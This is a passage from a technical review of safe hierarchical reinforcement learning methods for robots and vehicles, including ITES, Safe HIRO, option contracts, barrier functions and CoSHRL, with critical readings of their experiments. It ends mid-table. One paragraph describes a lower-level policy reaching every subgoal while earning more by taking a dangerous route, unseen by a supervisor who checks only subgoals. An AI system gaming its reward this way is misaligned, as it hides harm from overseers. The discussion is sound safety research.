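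Checking one random step reduces both problems but does not remove them. With k = 20, the checked step is only 10 steps ahead on average, but it is sometimes 19 steps ahead.

Gorbov and colleagues point out that the random check gives an unbiased estimate of the path's average safety. But this average can be high even when the robot is certain to break the rule. If exactly one of 19 imagined steps is certain to be unsafe, the average safety is still about 95%. A designer who cares about the chance of completing the route without any violation has to measure it separately.

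The introduction to the ITES paper describes the world model as a way to verify actions before the robot executes them. But in the published algorithm, the robot executes each action without checking it first, and the world model's check affects only how the policy learns. A designer should therefore not count on ITES to block a dangerous action at run time.

### What the ITES experiments found

The three main tasks were simulations. In two mazes, one C-shaped and one W-shaped, a four-legged robot called the Ant had 500 steps to reach a goal. Every step it spent too close to a wall had a cost of 1. In the third task, SafePusher, a robot arm had 100 steps to push an object to a target, and every step the object spent in a hazardous area had a cost of 1.

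Gorbov and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and evaluated it over 40 episodes. The table compares ITES with three methods that have no upper level. SafeDreamer plans in a learned world model, CUP limits the cost at each policy update, and TD3-Lagrangian puts an adjustable weight on the cost. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average cost per episode.

| Task | Cost budget | ITES | SafeDreamer | CUP | TD3-Lagrangian |
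|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88%, 15.2 | 0%, 13.0 | 0%, 6.8 | 13%, 133.5 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35%, 183.0 | 0%, 216.3 | 0%, 103.5 | 0%, 128.7 |
| SafePusher | 25 | 42%, 12.8 | 0%, 6.7 | 1%, 46.1 | 5%, 54.7 |

SafeDreamer and CUP had low costs in the C-shaped maze because, according to Gorbov and colleagues, they mostly stood still, not because they navigated carefully. Their reward was based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and the way around the wall first leads away from the goal.

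The table does not show how much of ITES's success comes from its safety features. HRAC, which has the same two levels but no protection against unsafe states, was about as successful in the C-shaped maze, as was HRAC-LAG, a version of HRAC with a Lagrange multiplier. The hierarchy therefore seems to explain most of the difference in success there. HRAC-LAG is the better comparison for safety. Gorbov and colleagues report a 42% reduction in cost in that maze, and they attribute ITES's advantage over HRAC-LAG to noise in that method's cost estimates.

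An agent within its budget may still break the rule often. In the W-shaped maze, ITES averaged 183 unsafe steps per episode, or 37% of the maximum episode length. Few designers would call the agent safe if each of those steps could damage a real robot.

The paper also claims that ITES met the budget consistently across seeds, but its results for the C-shaped maze cast doubt on this. The average cost there was 15.2, with a reported spread of 17.3. If the spread is the standard deviation across the five runs, at least one run exceeded the budget of 25, because five costs between 0 and 25 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above 14. If the spread is across episodes instead, some episodes exceeded the budget. The abstract of the journal version of *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* claims only that the average costs stayed below the budgets.

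On the simpler driving tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, ITES earned the most reward and stayed within the cost budget of 40, but was not always the safest method. In PointGoal1, where a small robot drives to a goal among hazardous zones, ITES scored 19.6 with an average cost of 32.8, while SafeDreamer scored 12 with a cost of 10.3. A designer who wants as few unsafe steps as possible might prefer SafeDreamer on this task.

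Gorbov and colleagues also removed parts of ITES to see what each contributed. In the C-shaped maze, the safety terms at the upper level reduced the cost substantially. Adding the imagined check at the lower level reduced the cost further and made it vary less. Without that check, the robot could violate the rule on its way to a safe subgoal.

In PointGoal1, ITES was much safer than a single-level agent that checked its actions in the same kind of world model. The single-level agent could look only 10 steps ahead, because the world model's predictions became unreliable over longer periods. ITES has the same limit, but its subgoals in that task are only 10 steps away, so the world model can predict the whole path to each one.

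The experiment without the cost critic was run only in PointGoal1, where the robot can drive through the hazardous zones. A maze would be a better test of whether the critic stops the higher level from setting subgoals behind obstacles, because the robot has to go around the maze's walls.

### Whether the results count harm during the warm-up

Before the main training, ITES takes 30,000 random steps to collect data for its world model and cost model. In the maze, that equals 60 full episodes. The average costs in the table come from evaluation episodes, so they exclude any harm during these random steps.

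Gorbov and colleagues also plot the cost rate over all steps in the environment. Taken literally, that would include the warm-up, but they do not say whether they start counting before or after it. The plot would hardly show which, because even a costly warm-up would add little to the rate over the whole of training. If 10% of the warm-up steps were unsafe, the robot would incur a cost of 3,000, twice what a budget of 25 allows over 60 episodes, but this would add only 0.003 to the cost rate over a million training steps.

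Harm continues after the warm-up. When the warm-up ended, the cost model recognised only 20–30% of the dangerous states in the C-shaped maze, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become reasonably accurate. A designer who trains on a real robot should count violations from the first random step. If the warm-up would cause too many, the designer could collect the data in a simulator or have a person steer the robot.

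### Safe HIRO and smooth costs

Safe HIRO corrects the lower level's unsafe actions, whereas ITES trains the lower level to avoid them. In *Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Schmoeller da Roza, Rasheed and colleagues (2022) combine subgoals with a safety layer that modifies the lower-level policy. In simulation, their method stayed in the safe region and lost less performance than a constrained agent without a hierarchy. The survey *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method with the same structure, in which the layer replaces a potentially risky action with a safe one. It warns that the reliability of the neural network behind such a layer may be hard to assess.

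According to Gorbov and colleagues, Safe HIRO needs a differentiable cost function, meaning one that changes smoothly with the state. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard is no use for training the layer, because it stays at 0 when the robot moves from three metres away to two. A cost that rises steadily as the robot approaches gives the layer a direction to avoid, but the designer must be able to measure the distance to the hazard.

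Gorbov and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated car that had to drive fast between two walls. ITES earned a reward of 750.1, and Safe HIRO earned 216. Safe HIRO did better on the benchmark's safety measure, where lower is safer, scoring −480 to ITES's −228.7. The comparison does not show which method is safer overall, because the measure depends on speed as well as distance to the walls, and Safe HIRO had distance information that ITES did not use. ITES also never entered the dangerous zone.

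### Planning with regions of attraction

Xiong and colleagues first ask where the robot might go on its way to a target. They train the lower level in an area without hazards, so the robot cannot enter one while it learns. Along with the policy, they train a function V that should be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. This is the same idea as in Lyapunov design, except that the function is a learned neural network.

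As long as V keeps falling, the robot stays in the set of states where V is no higher than it is now, called its current *region of attraction*. A planner given the locations of the hazards finds a path of waypoints to the goal. A monitor then tests possible targets between one waypoint and the next. For each target, it draws a circle on the floor large enough to contain every position in the robot's current region of attraction. It picks the target with the largest circle that touches no hazard, because small circles make the robot move slowly. It repeats this search at every step.

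Suppose the circle around a target has a radius of 1.3 m. If the nearest hazard is 1.5 m from the target, any route inside the circle is safe. If the hazard is 1.2 m away, the monitor rejects the target, even though the target itself is safe.

Xiong and colleagues tested the method with four simulated robots on three maps, running 100 episodes for each combination. The largest map had 128 hazardous zones. The robots entered a hazard in 0–8% of episodes and reached the goal in 92–100%. On the smallest map, the quadruped with the monitor took 252 steps on average to reach the goal and entered a hazard in 5% of its episodes. A controller that followed the planner's waypoints, and whose only safeguard was a penalty for entering hazards, took about 118 steps but entered a hazard in 18% of its episodes.

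The experiments also showed that safe waypoints alone are not enough. On the smallest map, following them reduced the violation rate of one simple robot from 66% to 8%. But for a quadruped that had learned under a cost limit, the rate rose from 9% to 36%. Xiong and colleagues explain that a robot following waypoints may visit more places and so meet more hazards. The quadruped also never reached the goal without the waypoints, so its original rate may have been low because it achieved so little.

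The guarantee would be complete only if V behaved correctly at every step. In 100,000 sampled steps per robot, it did so 97.1–99.7% of the time. The quadruped's failure rate was about 2.4%. On the largest map, where the quadruped took about 880 steps to reach the goal, the guarantee would therefore not cover about 21 steps per run. In addition, the numerical search that sets the radius of each circle may miss the farthest point of the region.

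The three methods require different knowledge before training or deployment:

| Method | What the designer must supply | How it protects the route |
|---|---|---|
| ITES | A conversion from states to subgoals, and a safe or unsafe label for every visited state | Trains both levels to avoid predicted costs |
| Safe HIRO | A cost that changes smoothly near a hazard | Corrects the lower level's actions |
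| Planner with regions of attraction | The positions of the hazards | Accepts a target only if the predicted region around it is clear |

A designer with an accurate map can use the planner and keep the agent out of hazards during training. Without a map, ITES is easier to apply, but the agent has to visit dangerous states to learn where they are. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* combines learning with planning. Its upper level uses the lower level's cost predictions to search for waypoints that keep the total cost within the limit.

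### Whether a hierarchy makes oversight easier

Subgoals may also help people supervise an agent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) suggests hierarchical reinforcement learning as one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an agent when people can check only a small part of what it does. The top level delegates work to sub-agents and gives each a synthetic reward for completing its part, and the sub-agents can do the same with their own sub-agents.

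The top level does not have to learn the details of each movement, so it may be able to learn from infrequent rewards. The lower levels still get frequent feedback from the levels above them. For example, a person might rate a cleaning robot once at the end of each job. The upper level would use the rating to learn which rooms to clean first. The lower level would learn to move without further ratings, using its distance to each subgoal as feedback.

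Hierarchy also has an engineering argument in its favour. The car and aviation industries build safety-critical systems from modules, partly because this makes failures easier to trace, according to *Reinforcement Learning*, an undated article from Fraunhofer, the research organisation where some of Safe HIRO's developers work. Smaller problems are also easier to understand and verify, and a person can read a list of subgoals more easily than thousands of motor commands.

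The main objection is that the lower level may satisfy its substitute reward in a way nobody wanted. In the cable example, the robot reaches every subgoal and earns more by taking the dangerous route. A supervisor who sees only the subgoals would see a series of safe places, all reached on time. Amodei and colleagues suggest that there may be useful parallels between hierarchical reinforcement learning and the safety problem. One parallel is that the upper level's reward for the lower level may leave out something the whole task depends on, just as a designer's reward may leave out something the designer cares about.

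ITES partly answers the objection, because its upper level learns from how unsafe each journey was as well as from the task reward. But this requires a safety label for every step. In the experiments, the simulator supplies these labels. Occasional ratings may be enough to teach an agent which subgoals are useful, but they cannot show where on the route the harm occurred. On a real robot, a bump sensor could label collisions automatically, but a person would still have to notice a scratched floor or a frightened pedestrian.

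## Checking that safe options stay safe in combination

An agent runs options or subgoals one after another, so testing each one alone may not show that the sequence is safe. In a simplified statement, Jain and colleagues (2021) suggest that a whole hierarchy is automatically safe if every part of it respects the safety conditions. They give this as a reason to study the safety of options and do not prove it. The claim is true under two conditions, and a designer who relies on it has to check both.

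### When the claim holds

Let G be a set of permitted states that is the same for all options. The claim holds if

- every option that starts in G keeps the agent in G at every step
- every option ends in a state where another of these options can start

These conditions apply the worst-case rule to a collection of options that share one set of permitted states, G. If the agent starts in G, each option keeps it there and ends where another can start, so the agent stays in G whichever options the policy over options selects.

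### How a sequence of safe options can fail

**Dead ends.** Suppose a robot's "cross the hall" option keeps clear of the walls at any speed up to 2 m/s and reaches the doorway at 2 m/s. The "go through the door" option is safe only if it starts below 1 m/s. Each option passes its own safety test, but if the robot has no option that can brake in time, it hits the door frame. Option C in the earlier comparison had a similar problem, because it always left the robot where every next option led to a collision.

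**Accumulated risk.** If an agent runs ten options in a row and each is 99% safe, the chance that all ten finish without a violation is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

so roughly one sequence in ten contains a violation. After 50 options the chance of a clean run is only about 61%. For ten options to be 99% safe together, each would have to be about 99.9% safe. The failures do not have to be independent for 90.4% to be a valid lower limit, provided each option is at least 99% safe from every state in which it may start, whatever happened before. An average of 99% over starting states is not enough.

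Under a shared safety cost budget of 10, two options with an expected cost of 6 each are acceptable individually, but running both has an expected cost of 12. Whether the second is acceptable therefore depends on how much of the budget the first has used. Hong and Williams (2022) point out in *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* that this dependence removes much of the appeal of a hierarchy, which is that a designer can work on each high-level action separately.

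### Entry and exit conditions as contracts

One way to prevent dead ends is to write down what each option requires at its start and what it promises at its end. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, give every option a set of entry conditions I, which is its initiation set, a set of exit conditions F, and a time limit T. The option's contract is

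P(the option reaches F within T steps | it starts in s) ≥ p, for every s in I

where p is the lowest success rate the designer accepts. An option that reaches F ends there. If it runs out of time first, it has failed, and the whole agent stops.

The contracts must also ensure that, for any two options, the exit set of one lies entirely inside the entry set of the other or doesn't overlap it at all. In the doorway example, "cross the hall" can end at speeds up to 2 m/s, but "go through the door" can start only at speeds up to 1 m/s, so the sets partly overlap and the pair breaks the rule. The designer can fix this by making the first option slow to 1 m/s or less before it ends. When every pair follows the rule, the same options are available wherever in its exit set an option ends, so the upper level doesn't need the exact state to determine which options are available.

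Neary and colleagues use the contracts to build a small model of the upper level. In this model, choosing an option leads to its exit set with probability p and to a failure state with probability 1 − p. They prove that, for any policy over options in the model,

P(the real agent reaches the goal) ≥ P(the model reaches its goal)

The proof matches each sequence of options that reaches the goal in the model with a separate group of real runs whose total probability is at least as high. So if every option satisfies its contract, a plan that succeeds with probability 0.95 in the model succeeds with at least that probability in the real environment.

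The model can also be used to turn a requirement on the whole task into a target success rate for each option. In one example, an agent in a labyrinth has to reach the goal with probability 0.95, and touching lava in some of the rooms means failure. An optimisation program finds the smallest success rates that satisfy the requirement. If the best route has three rooms, each option needs a rate of at least 0.95^(1/3), about 98.3%. The agent trains the option furthest below its target, measures it again, and recalculates the targets.

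If one of the three options can't do better than 96% within its training allowance, the program raises the targets for the other two to about 99.5%. If the option can't do better than 94%, no success rate for the other two can make up the difference, and the program must find a route that avoids that room. When no route is left, it reports that the requirement cannot be met, and the designer can relax it, allow more training, or split the task differently.

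The designer can retrain or replace an option's policy without looking at the rest of the agent, and the guarantee still holds as long as the new policy meets the same contract. In one experiment, Neary and colleagues reused trained options in a new environment, and before the agent had taken a step there, the model correctly predicted that the combination would meet its requirement.

The theorem leaves three things for the designer to establish.

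The theorem requires each option's success rate to be a true lower limit for every entry state. Neary and colleagues estimate these rates from test runs, so the inputs are inexact even though the theorem is exact. If the designer believes that each of ten options run in sequence succeeds 99% of the time, the model predicts about 90% success for the whole sequence. If the real rate for each option is 98%, the sequence succeeds only about 82% of the time.

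The agent also has to notice when it has reached an exit condition. An earlier version, *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), left agents with partial information to future work. The 2023 theorem covers these agents, but it assumes some mechanism ends each option as soon as the agent reaches the option's exit set.

Finally, the contract concerns success, which does not always mean safety. In the labyrinth, a successful run is also safe, because an agent that touches lava has failed. But a robot that crosses a live cable and still reaches its exit on time has met its contract. The designer therefore has to count any run with a safety violation as a failure, even if the robot could carry on. A harmless delay also counts as a failure in the model, so an agent that completes 95% of its tasks may have accidents in far fewer than 5% of them. The designer still has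 to make sure that an agent that runs out of time stops somewhere safe.

A contract is only as good as its requirements. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025), which cites this framework, is about improving such requirements automatically.

### Enforcing safety below the choice of options

A designer can also leave the upper level unconstrained and have the lower level block every unsafe movement. Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günnemann (2023) take this approach in *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, with planning at the upper level and the safety constraints at the lower one. In simulation, their agent kept its performance in cases where prioritizing safety made a single-level agent perform worse.

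Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, in *HMARL-CBF* (2025), combine the same division with a formal guarantee, for many vehicles that share a road. Each vehicle chooses among five options: cruise, speed up, slow down, change lanes to the left, and change lanes to the right. While an option runs, a *control barrier function* limits what it may do. This is a function b that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At every moment the controller must satisfy

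rate of change of b ≥ −α(b)

where α(b) is zero at b = 0 and grows with b. Suppose a robot has to stay at least 1 m from a wall, b is its distance minus 1, and α(b) is 0.5 × b per second. At 5 m from the wall, b is 4 and the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s. At 2 m, b is 1 and the limit is 0.5 m/s. The closer it gets, the more slowly it has to go, so it never crosses the line.

A car cannot change its speed instantly, so Ahmad and colleagues also describe a version of the condition for controls that affect b only after a delay. At each step, a small optimisation program computes the acceleration and steering that best serve the current option while satisfying one such inequality for every nearby vehicle and for the edges of the road. Training adjusts the program's parameters but never removes the inequalities.

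Their theorem states that if the inequalities hold, the options are safe, and therefore so is the whole agent. This follows from the property in the example that a vehicle stays in the safe set if it starts there and always satisfies the inequality, no matter which option is running. At least in the model, this avoids all three failures. Any option can follow any other, there is no small risk per option to add up, and there is no budget to share.

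The theorem assumes that every inequality holds when it first applies, for instance when another vehicle comes into view, and that the program finds controls that satisfy all the inequalities together at every step. If one vehicle brakes hard in front of the car and another is close behind, no controls may satisfy them all. The inequalities also have to describe the vehicle correctly. Ahmad and colleagues calculated them from a simplified model of a car, while a physics engine moved the simulated vehicles.

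They tested the method in five traffic scenes with 15 to 40 vehicles, using five training runs per scene and five test episodes for each. A vehicle succeeded if it reached its destination and failed if it crashed or left the road. The table gives success rates for one version of the method, two modified versions, and the best result among four other multi-agent methods.

| Scene | Full method | Options chosen at random | Options without barrier constraints | Best other method |
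|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 99% | 94% | 0% | 48% |
| Intersection | 97% | 86% | 14% | 73% |
| Roundabout | 99% | 68% | 0% | 85% |
| Bottleneck | 99% | 65% | 0% | 75% |
| Tollgate | 99% | 91% | 0% | 11% |

The barrier constraints clearly matter, but they may not explain the whole drop, because the version without them also used a different controller. The success rate of at least 95% claimed in the abstract holds for most results, but one variant reached only 93% at the intersection. Even 99% per vehicle is modest in dense traffic, because if failures were independent, all 40 vehicles at a tollgate would arrive safely only about 67% of the time.

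The results with random choices are the most relevant to the claim that the lower level keeps the agent safe whatever the upper level does. If that were strictly true, random choices could slow vehicles or get them lost but could not make them crash. Success fell to 65% at the bottleneck, but the table does not separate crashes from other failures. Ahmad and colleagues mention elsewhere that vehicles sometimes got stuck and timed out, so crashes may not account for the whole drop. A designer who wants to rely on the lower level alone should test it with random choices and count crashes separately.

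When Ahmad and colleagues narrowed the lanes from 3.5 m to 3.25 m, success at the intersection fell from 97% to 90%, because some vehicles got stuck while changing lanes and others hit the edge of the road. Adding traffic made less difference, with 94% success when 40 vehicles shared the intersection instead of 30. With a newly trained upper level, the options trained at the intersection also reached 96% success in both the merging and roundabout scenes.

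### Dividing a cost budget between options

Barrier constraints suit rules that the agent must never break. When small violations are acceptable up to a total limit, the options have to share that limit.

Suppose the budget is 10 and a task takes three options that need at least 6, 1 and 1. The total is 8, so the plan fits. If the designer splits the budget equally, each option may use at most 3.33. The first option needs 6, so the agent can't use it, even though the other two leave most of their shares unused.

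Letting each option use whatever is left has the opposite problem. Suppose the first option also has a faster version that uses 9 of the 10 units in the budget. An agent that favors speed chooses it, leaving 1 unit when the other two options need 2.

The agent can avoid both mistakes by holding back enough for the rest of the task. The last two options need 2, so the first may cost up to 8, which permits the version that costs 6 and rules out the one that costs 9. This requires estimating the lowest possible cost of the rest of the task. ITES's cost critic makes a related estimate, but it predicts the cost under the agent's current behaviour.

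In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) develop this idea for agents that choose one step at a time and learn from recorded data. They compute the lowest expected future cost after each action and permit the action only if this cost is within the remaining budget. Every state that passes the same test has at least one permitted action.

Brahmanage and Kumar warn that subtracting costs from the budget as they occur works only if outcomes are certain. Suppose the first option costs 0 or 12 with equal probability. Its average cost is 6, which brings the plan's expected total to 8, within a budget of 10. But if the option costs 12, the agent has −2 left and no permitted action, even though the plan was acceptable at the start. When outcomes are random, they therefore update a different quantity instead of the exact remaining budget.

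### Searching for the best division

With more options and several versions of each, finding a good division by hand becomes impractical. Hong and Williams search for one automatically. In their example, a robot has to leave a burning building with six rooms as fast as possible while keeping the expected damage from fire below a limit. The corridors are always clear, but each door is locked with probability 0.1, and a locked door forces the robot to take another route. Each walk from one landmark to the next is an option with its own planning problem.

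An option that may not run adds its expected damage multiplied by its chance of running. Suppose a robot takes a detour only if a door is locked, which has a probability of 0.1. If the detour's expected damage is 20, it adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 to the total. An option that rarely runs can therefore have a limit larger than the whole budget without pushing the total over budget.

Their algorithm uses *branch and bound*, a search that divides the possible budget splits into regions and discards the hopeless ones without examining every split. For each region it makes two calculations:

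1. For an optimistic estimate, it assumes that each option is as fast as its largest share in the region allows but costs only as much as its smallest share. No real plan in the region can be faster than this.
2. For an actual plan, it finds a policy for each option within its share and adds up what those policies really cost. If the total is within the budget, the robot has a plan it can use.

The algorithm then takes the region with the best optimistic estimate, cuts it in half, and repeats. It stops when the best plan found is about as fast as the best optimistic estimate.

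In the example with a budget of 10, the search begins with a region where each option may use from 0 to 10. The first option runs its fast version, which uses 9, and the plan fails because the total of 11 exceeds the budget. A region that gives the first option between 0 and 5 contains no plan, because the option needs at least 6. When the search reaches a region that gives the first option between 5 and 7.5, the option has to run the version that uses 6, and the total of 8 fits the budget.

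Hong and Williams prove that the search ends with the best plan if the planner for each option also runs to the end. That can take too long, so they used the quickest approximation in their experiments. They compared it with a standard solver that treated the building as a single grid of 18,644 states, using seven damage limits between 0.01 and 10. The solver needed 127 to 405 seconds. The hierarchical search had a usable plan within 20% of the solver's time in every case, and after half the solver's time its plans were at most 1.19% slower than the best possible. The paper's text also gives 1.19% as the largest gap after 20% of the time, but its table lists 1.74% for a damage limit of 8.

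Having a safe plan early is valuable in an evacuation because the robot can start moving if time runs out. But the test covers only one building, and the algorithm needs the probability of every movement and every locked door. Raising the damage limit from 0.01 to 10 cut the best expected evacuation time by only 2.4%, from 145.71 to 142.18, though the limit may matter more in other tasks.

The limit also applies only to average damage. Entering a hazardous state causes 50 units of damage, so this could happen in one evacuation out of five with an expected damage of 10.

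### Why worst-case averages do not simply add up

A designer who cares about bad runs can limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs, instead of the overall average. This limit is harder to divide between options because the conditional value at risk of a combination depends on whether the options' accidents tend to coincide. Expected costs add up regardless, so two options that each cost 5 on average cost 10 on average together.

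Suppose each of two options has a 5% chance of an accident with a cost of 100 and otherwise costs nothing. Over the worst 5% of runs, each option averages 100, and adding the two gives 200. But if the accidents are independent, both happen in only 0.25% of runs. The worst 5% of combined runs then consists of 0.25% with a cost of 200 and 4.75% with a cost of 100, so the average is

(0.0025 × 200 + 0.0475 × 100) / 0.05 = 105

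If the limit were 150, adding the separate figures would reject a pair of options that easily meets it. The sum is a cautious estimate because the true figure is never higher. The two are equal when the bad cases coincide, for example if the same wet floor causes both accidents. The designer therefore needs to know the whole distribution of each option's cost and how the costs depend on each other.

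### How CoSHRL plans within a cost limit

*Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* presents a method called Constrained Search with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning, or CoSHRL. The lower level learns to travel between nearby points chosen at random throughout the environment. It gets a reward of −1 per step, so its value estimates measure distance, and it ignores safety cost when choosing its movements. The upper level combines these trips as options, using the cost distribution that a neural network predicts for each.

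The upper level plans a route with a tree of points that grows outwards from the start:

1. It picks a new point at random, close to the tree.
2. It connects the point to the nearby part of the tree that gives the shortest total route, counting only routes that keep within the cost limit.
3. It checks whether the new point offers a shorter way to other nearby points, again within the limit, and reroutes them if so.
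4. When a point lies near the goal, it saves the route, and after a fixed number of points it returns the best one.

To check a route, the search combines the cost distributions of all its trips by *convolution*, which adds every pair of possible costs and multiplies their probabilities. It then averages the worst cases for the total. In the example with two accidents, it would find an average of 105 and accept the pair under a limit of 150. However, multiplying the probabilities assumes that the costs are independent. If both accidents come from the same wet floor, the true figure is 200, but the search would still calculate 105 and accept the pair. A designer who suspects a common cause can add the separate figures instead and tolerate a more cautious route.

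The lower level doesn't use the limit, so the designer can change the limit without retraining anything, and the search finds a different route. An agent with a limit built into its policy would usually need retraining.

The paper proves that the best route found approaches the best possible one as the number of points grows, and that every route the search returns is within the limit. The result depends on accurate estimates of distance and cost, and the method assumes that the lower level reliably reaches each waypoint. For each point, the published algorithm keeps only the shortest route that is within the limit. In the example with a budget of 10, it would keep the fast version of the first leg, with a cost of 9, and drop the one with a cost of 6. The last two legs would then bring the total to 11. Because the search could miss a plan that fits the budget, a designer should test it on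 tasks where an early shortcut uses up most of the budget.

### What the CoSHRL experiments found

The first safety test was a maze with walls and two hazardous areas, where each step in a hazard had a cost of 1. With cost limits of 4, 7 and 10, CoSHRL reached the goal in nearly 100% of runs and exceeded the limit in 4%, 6% and 6% of runs, respectively. Two single-level methods that also limit costs hardly ever reached the goal, which suggests that the hierarchy was necessary for a task this long. Their costs are weak evidence of how safe they are, because they so rarely crossed the maze.

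In a second version of the maze, each hazardous step added a random cost of 0, 1 or 2. CoSHRL was tested in 100 runs at each of three settings, which set a limit of 10 on the average cost over the worst 90%, 50% or 10% of runs. It was compared with SORB, an earlier planner that also combines short learned trips but cannot limit cost.

| Method | Average cost | Average of the worst 10% | Runs with a cost above 10 | Path length |
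|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, limit on the worst 90% | 7.90 | 14.67 | 16% | 47.83 |
| CoSHRL, limit on the worst 50% | 6.68 | 13.22 | 11% | 48.58 |
| CoSHRL, limit on the worst 10% | 6.47 | 12.11 | 7% | 48.60 |
| SORB | 8.06 | 15.14 | 30.5% | 52.98 |

Stricter settings left fewer runs above 10 and lengthened the path by less than 2%. CoSHRL met the limit when it applied to the average of the worst 90% or 50% of runs, with averages of 8.47 and 9.20. When it applied to the worst 10%, the average was 12.11, above the limit of 10. The paper attributes this to the neural network, which represents costs by a limited set of values and cuts off the rare, very high ones. The error is therefore largest for the worst runs, which matter most to a cautious designer, so the designer should set a lower limit in the search than the one the robot has to meet.

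The random costs in this maze were independent from one step to the next, so the experiment does not test what happens when bad luck on one trip makes bad luck on the next more likely.

In the last test, the agent saw only images from its own point of view and had to cross a labyrinth with a hazardous area in the middle. CoSHRL succeeded in more than 95% of runs and exceeded cost limits of 0, 4 and 8 in 2%, 4% and 5% of runs. SORB took shorter paths than CoSHRL did under the stricter limits, but exceeded a cost of 8 in more than half of its runs. A designer who sets a limit of 0 wants to keep the agent out of the hazard altogether, but CoSHRL's agent still entered it in 2% of runs, because the search checks predicted costs before the agent sets off and the lower level does nothing to avoid the hazard on the way.

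## Blocking an option before it starts and stopping it partway

CoSHRL's route planning does not provide protection at run time. A designer who wants that protection can keep a dangerous option from starting, stop an option that has become dangerous, or correct single actions while the option continues. These safeguards catch different failures and can interfere with each other.

### How Probabilistic Option Shielding estimates safety

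Accelerating towards a green traffic light is safe at that moment, but it may leave too little room to stop if the light turns red. Ascari and colleagues use this example to explain why a shield has to check beyond the next action. Their method, Probabilistic Option Shielding, estimates the probability that each option will finish safely and makes the upper level less likely to choose options with a low probability.

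Calculating this probability exactly would require a model of how the environment changes. The agent instead learns it with a *safety critic*, a table or neural network that holds an estimate P̂(safe | s, o) for every state and option. Each time the agent takes a primitive action a during option o and moves from s to s′, it computes a target:

y = P(safe | s, a) × ( β_o(s′) + [1 − β_o(s′)] P̂(safe | s′, o) )

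This is the recursive equation for safe completion, applied to the one step the agent observed instead of averaged over all possible steps. Logical rules supply the first factor, the chance that the action is safe. The agent then moves its old estimate towards the target:

P̂(safe | s, o) ← P̂(safe | s, o) + α [ y − P̂(safe | s, o) ]

Suppose the old estimate is 0.90, the action is 99% safe, the option cannot end in s′, and the estimate at s′ is 0.80. The target is then 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792, so a step size α of 0.1 lowers the old estimate to about 0.889. If the option were certain to end in s′, the target would be 0.99 and the estimate would rise to 0.909.

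Each update passes information about a hazard back by only one step. If the agent keeps its estimates in a table and updates them in order, a hazard at the end of a ten-step option may take ten runs to affect the estimate at the start, which is the one the shield uses. Ascari and colleagues' neural critic speeds this up by storing past steps and learning from them repeatedly.

### Why the theorem limits how long an option can run

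The target contains the critic's own estimates, so repeated updates might not converge. Ascari and colleagues prove that they do for the exact equation, provided every option is certain to end within some fixed number of steps N. The equation then has exactly one solution, and applying it N times reaches that solution from any starting estimates.

The proof compares two sets of starting estimates. After k applications of the equation, they differ by at most

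P(the option is still running after k steps) × the original difference

because the starting estimates matter only on runs that have not ended yet. If no option lasts more than five steps, a designer who starts with every estimate at 0 and another who starts with every estimate at 1 have identical results after five rounds.

The same bound shows that the condition is stricter than necessary. An option that stops with probability 1/10 at each step has no time limit, but after 50 rounds the difference is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and it keeps shrinking. The answer can be ambiguous only for options that might run forever.

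The theorem assumes that the agent can calculate the average over next states. It does not prove that a learned critic is accurate. A neural-network critic may be badly wrong in states the agent has rarely visited, which often include dangerous ones.

### How reweighting can hide danger

The shield reweights options by the same rule that a step-level shield applies to actions, with the policy over options μ in place of the action policy:

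μ⁺(o | s) = P(safe | s, o) μ(o | s) / Σ P(safe | s, o′) μ(o′ | s)

Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose either of two options, with safety 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying each option's probability by its safety gives 0.45 and 0.05, and dividing these by their sum of 0.5 gives new probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The chance of a run without a violation rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

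If both options have a safety of 0.01, the products are 0.005 each and their sum is 0.01. Rescaling then gives each option a probability of 0.5, the same as if both were perfectly safe, even though 99% of runs contain a violation.

A low sum in the denominator does reveal the problem in this case, because the sum is the average safety before reweighting. But the sum can also be low when a safe option exists. If the policy gives a 99% probability to an option with a safety of 0.01 and 1% to an option with a safety of 0.99, the sum is only about 0.02. A designer should therefore check the safety of the best available option and provide a fallback for when that is too low, such as the emergency braking that De Cooman and Suykens gave their car. Ascari and colleagues' agent had no option for waiting.

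A strong preference can also outweigh the shield. If the policy prefers, by 99 to 1, an option with a safety of 0.1 over one with a safety of 0.9, the shielded agent still chooses the dangerous option 92% of the time. Blocking every option below a fixed safety threshold would prevent this. However, if the critic wrongly rated a harmless option below the threshold, the agent would never run it and so would never collect the data from it to correct the mistake.

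### What the LogiCity experiments found

Ascari and colleagues tested the shield in LogiCity, a simulated city where the agent earns a reward of 1 for driving from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Each of its four options drives to the next intersection in one direction. In half the episodes it is school time, and pedestrians stand on the shortest route. The large map has 43 × 43 cells and a military zone that is always forbidden, so the safe route takes a long detour. The stochastic map uses the smaller grid, and the car sometimes repeats its last move on it.

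The five baselines all learned with the same algorithm. Two chose single moves, one without protection and one with a step-level shield. The other three chose among the same four options. One of these had no protection, one had a penalty in its reward for each violation, and one had a cost limit enforced by a Lagrange multiplier. Ascari and colleagues trained every agent for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds. They tested one critic trained beforehand and another trained online with the policy. The table shows how much the option shield reduced violations over training.

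| Map | Compared with | Pretrained critic | Critic learned online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options, no protection | Violations near zero | 87% fewer |
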